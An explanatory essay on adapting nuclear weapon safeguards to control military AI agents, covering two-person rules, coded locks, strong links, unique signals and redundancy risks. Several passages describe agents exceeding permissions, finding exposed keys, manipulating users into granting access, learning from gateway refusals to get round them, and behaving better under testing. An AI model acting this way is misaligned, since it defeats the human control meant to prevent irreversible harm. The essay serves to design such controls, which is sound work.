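The two-person rule requires at least two certified people who understand the task to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must be able to spot an incorrect or unauthorised act, which protects against a lone saboteur and many honest mistakes. For an agent, the closest equivalent is to have two officers approve a dangerous tool call. Replacing them with AI reviewers would weaken the rule. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that giving an action and its review to separate agents provides less security than giving them to separate people. The same planted text might manipulate two copies of one model.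 Human oversight is also harder because two people can't watch an agent make hundreds of tool calls an hour the way they can watch a technician replace a part.

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. It stops a thief, or a crew acting without orders, even if they have the weapon. An agent's weapon could similarly require a digital signature that an authorised person issues for one strike, using a key the agent can't reach. Unlike a bomb, however, an agent could try to get the authorisation itself. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that a highly capable AI system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more permissions. An agent may also find a key that somebody has left exposed, as one of OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face.

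Environmental sensing devices keep the arming circuit inactive until the weapon experiences the acceleration or air pressure of a launch or drop. They prevent a detonation in a storehouse or on a lorry, though at Goldsboro they couldn't distinguish an accident from an attack. A gateway could similarly refuse an agent's order to fire an interceptor unless a separate radar shows an incoming object. The comparison fails if the agent can write to the radar data, because the agent could then create the condition that the gateway checks for, whereas a stored bomb can't produce its own acceleration.

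In modern nuclear weapons, a barrier surrounds the parts needed for detonation, and rugged switches called strong links control the path through it. They stop stray electricity even in a severe accident. Each weapon typically has two, one that responds to a signal of human intent and one that responds to a signal of the expected flight path. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a similar design for agents, in which any one of several gates can veto an action and no learned component can authorise a consequential one. Many risk systems combine scores instead. If a proposed strike scores 95 for location, 90 for timing and 10 for identity, the average of 65 would pass a threshold of 60, but a separate identity gate would reject the strike. Engineers can heat, crush and shock a mechanical switch to learn how it fails, but a software gateway has many more possible states, some of which may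 contain undiscovered flaws.

A weak link is a part that a weapon needs in order to fire but fails early in an accident. In a fire, it has to fail before the strong links, which block the firing signal, so that the weapon is already unable to fire when they stop working. Wolfgang compares this to a race between an ice cream bar and a steel lock. An agent's credentials could work the same way if they expired whenever the gateway lost contact with its log. But engineers know roughly how hot a weapon gets before its strong links fail, and nobody knows of a similar warning sign that reliably appears before an agent gets round a gateway. An enemy could also disable an agent defending a network by cutting the gateway's connection to the log.

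Personnel reliability checks are meant to keep unsuitable people away from nuclear weapons. They include a background investigation, a medical evaluation, a check of qualifications and an interview, followed by periodic reviews. Testing a model before deployment and monitoring it afterwards serve a similar purpose. However, a fault in a model affects every copy, so the problem can't be solved by removing one copy, as it might be by removing one unreliable officer. A new tool or prompt can also suddenly change an agent's behaviour, and a model may behave better when it detects a test.

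### The unique signal

The signal that operates a strong link must be one that an accident almost never produces. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1993) explains how Sandia chooses it. The signal is a sequence of two types of events, A and B, which the strong link receives one at a time. A wrong event locks the strong link in the safe position.

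For a sequence of 24 events, a source that produces A and B at random with equal probability has a one in 2²⁴ chance of getting it right, or about one in 17 million. But accidents aren't evenly random. Suppose the correct sequence is 23 As followed by a B, and damaged wiring produces A 23 times out of 24. The chance of a match is then:

(23/24)²³ × (1/24) ≈ 0.016, or about one in 64

A sequence that alternates between A and B is even worse, because a loose wire swinging between two contacts could produce it in full. Spray and Cooper therefore recommend equal numbers of As and Bs, and as close as possible to equal numbers of the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB.

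Approval for an agent's actions should likewise take a form that ordinary messages don't. In one test, an automated reply told GPT-6 Astra to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes treated this as permission to attack. A gateway that required an officer to enter the target, the effect and the time limit in separate fields wouldn't accept that reply.

An agent that knows the format can easily produce an unlikely sequence. The nuclear pattern is usually fixed and unclassified, so it protects against lightning and short circuits but not against people who know it. Nuclear weapons rely on coded locks and guards for that. An agent's approval form would likewise need a secret signature to prevent forgery.

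### Safeguards that create new failures

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that we should expect serious accidents in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and pass on failures quickly. Adding a safety device can make matters worse by creating more interactions. The lanyards at Goldsboro created a similar problem. They allowed the crew to pull the pins without having to reach them, but they also made it possible for the pins to be pulled in a crash.

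In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan makes a related argument that adding guards can make a nuclear site less secure. One reason is common-mode error, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards or an added safeguard damages the whole system. Another is social shirking, in which people relax because they expect someone else to catch a problem. A third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected.

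Suppose a site has a 10 percent chance of an attack each year, and each guard independently fails to stop it 20 percent of the time. Each guard also has a 0.1 percent chance of being a saboteur who succeeds. With n guards, the yearly risk is roughly:

0.1 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.001 × n

The risk falls from 2.1 percent with one guard to 0.38 percent with three, but is back up to 0.50 percent with five. Like an extra guard, an AI monitor that can read every agent's log and stop any mission can also add risk, because an attacker who takes it over gains all of that access. Officers may also approve tool calls too readily, and commanders may give agents wider permissions, because they expect a monitor to check the calls later.

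Defenders of redundancy can reply that these are arguments for choosing safeguards carefully, not for having few of them. If the designers of the Goldsboro bombs had settled for three safeguards and left out the ready-safe switch, one of the bombs would probably have destroyed much of the surrounding area. Strong and weak links also avoid some of Sagan's problems, because a switch can't become complacent or disloyal. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. Sagan's argument is therefore stronger against adding people or copies of the same monitor than against adding a barrier that works on a different principle, such as a mechanical lock on a gun that an agent controls.

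### An opponent that plans, and acts all day

The biggest difference between a weapon and an agent is that an agent can look for a way round its controls. Designers of the unique signal tried to ensure that an accidental source could do no better than chance, but a capable agent can learn from each refusal. If a gateway used a 24-event sequence, showed which event was wrong and allowed another try, an agent would fail at most 24 times, whereas random guessing would take about 17 million attempts on average. A strong link prevents this by locking at the first mistake, while ordinary software usually returns an error message and lets the caller try again. An armed force could lock an agent out after one refused request for a dangerous action, though an honest mistake might then end the mission.

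Guards, coded locks and devices that disable a nuclear weapon when someone tampers with it are all designed to stop human intruders who can plan. But such an intruder normally starts outside the fence and has limited time, while an AI agent starts inside the network with a legitimate account.

Agents also act far more often than nuclear weapons have accidents. If 100,000 agents each made 100 tool calls a day, and one call in a million caused serious harm, there would be ten such failures every day. Even at one in a billion, there would be one about every 100 days. People could not approve every call at that volume. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, observes that commercial agents tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests. With those guardrails, a learned component authorises actions, which the strong-link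 approach is meant to avoid.

The most practical approach is to reserve nuclear-style controls for a few irreversible actions, such as firing a missile, and to use tight permissions and automatic checks for the rest. The military would also have to watch for small actions that are harmful in combination. An agent that can't fire a missile may still be able to alter a target record, move a sensor and draft the order that an officer signs.

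### Commitments to human control of nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement has no legal force and doesn't provide for inspections. Biden left office two months later, so the statement's value in 2026 depends on whether President Trump and Xi choose to honour it.

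US law is also fairly weak on this point. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This policy carries no penalty. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal money for autonomous systems that launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

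These measures mostly concern the decision to launch and its execution, and they still allow AI systems to advise the people who decide. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) recommends a binding ban on AI launch decisions, even under human oversight, and either a ban or tight technical limits on AI advice about nuclear strategy. Limits on advice may be hard to define, because software that filters satellite warnings can influence a president as much as software that recommends a strike. In simulated crises, some models have changed their nuclear recommendations when researchers asked the same question again. A strong link can require a person to enter the signal before a nuclear weapon can fire, but it does not protect against that person acting on a false warning from an AI system.
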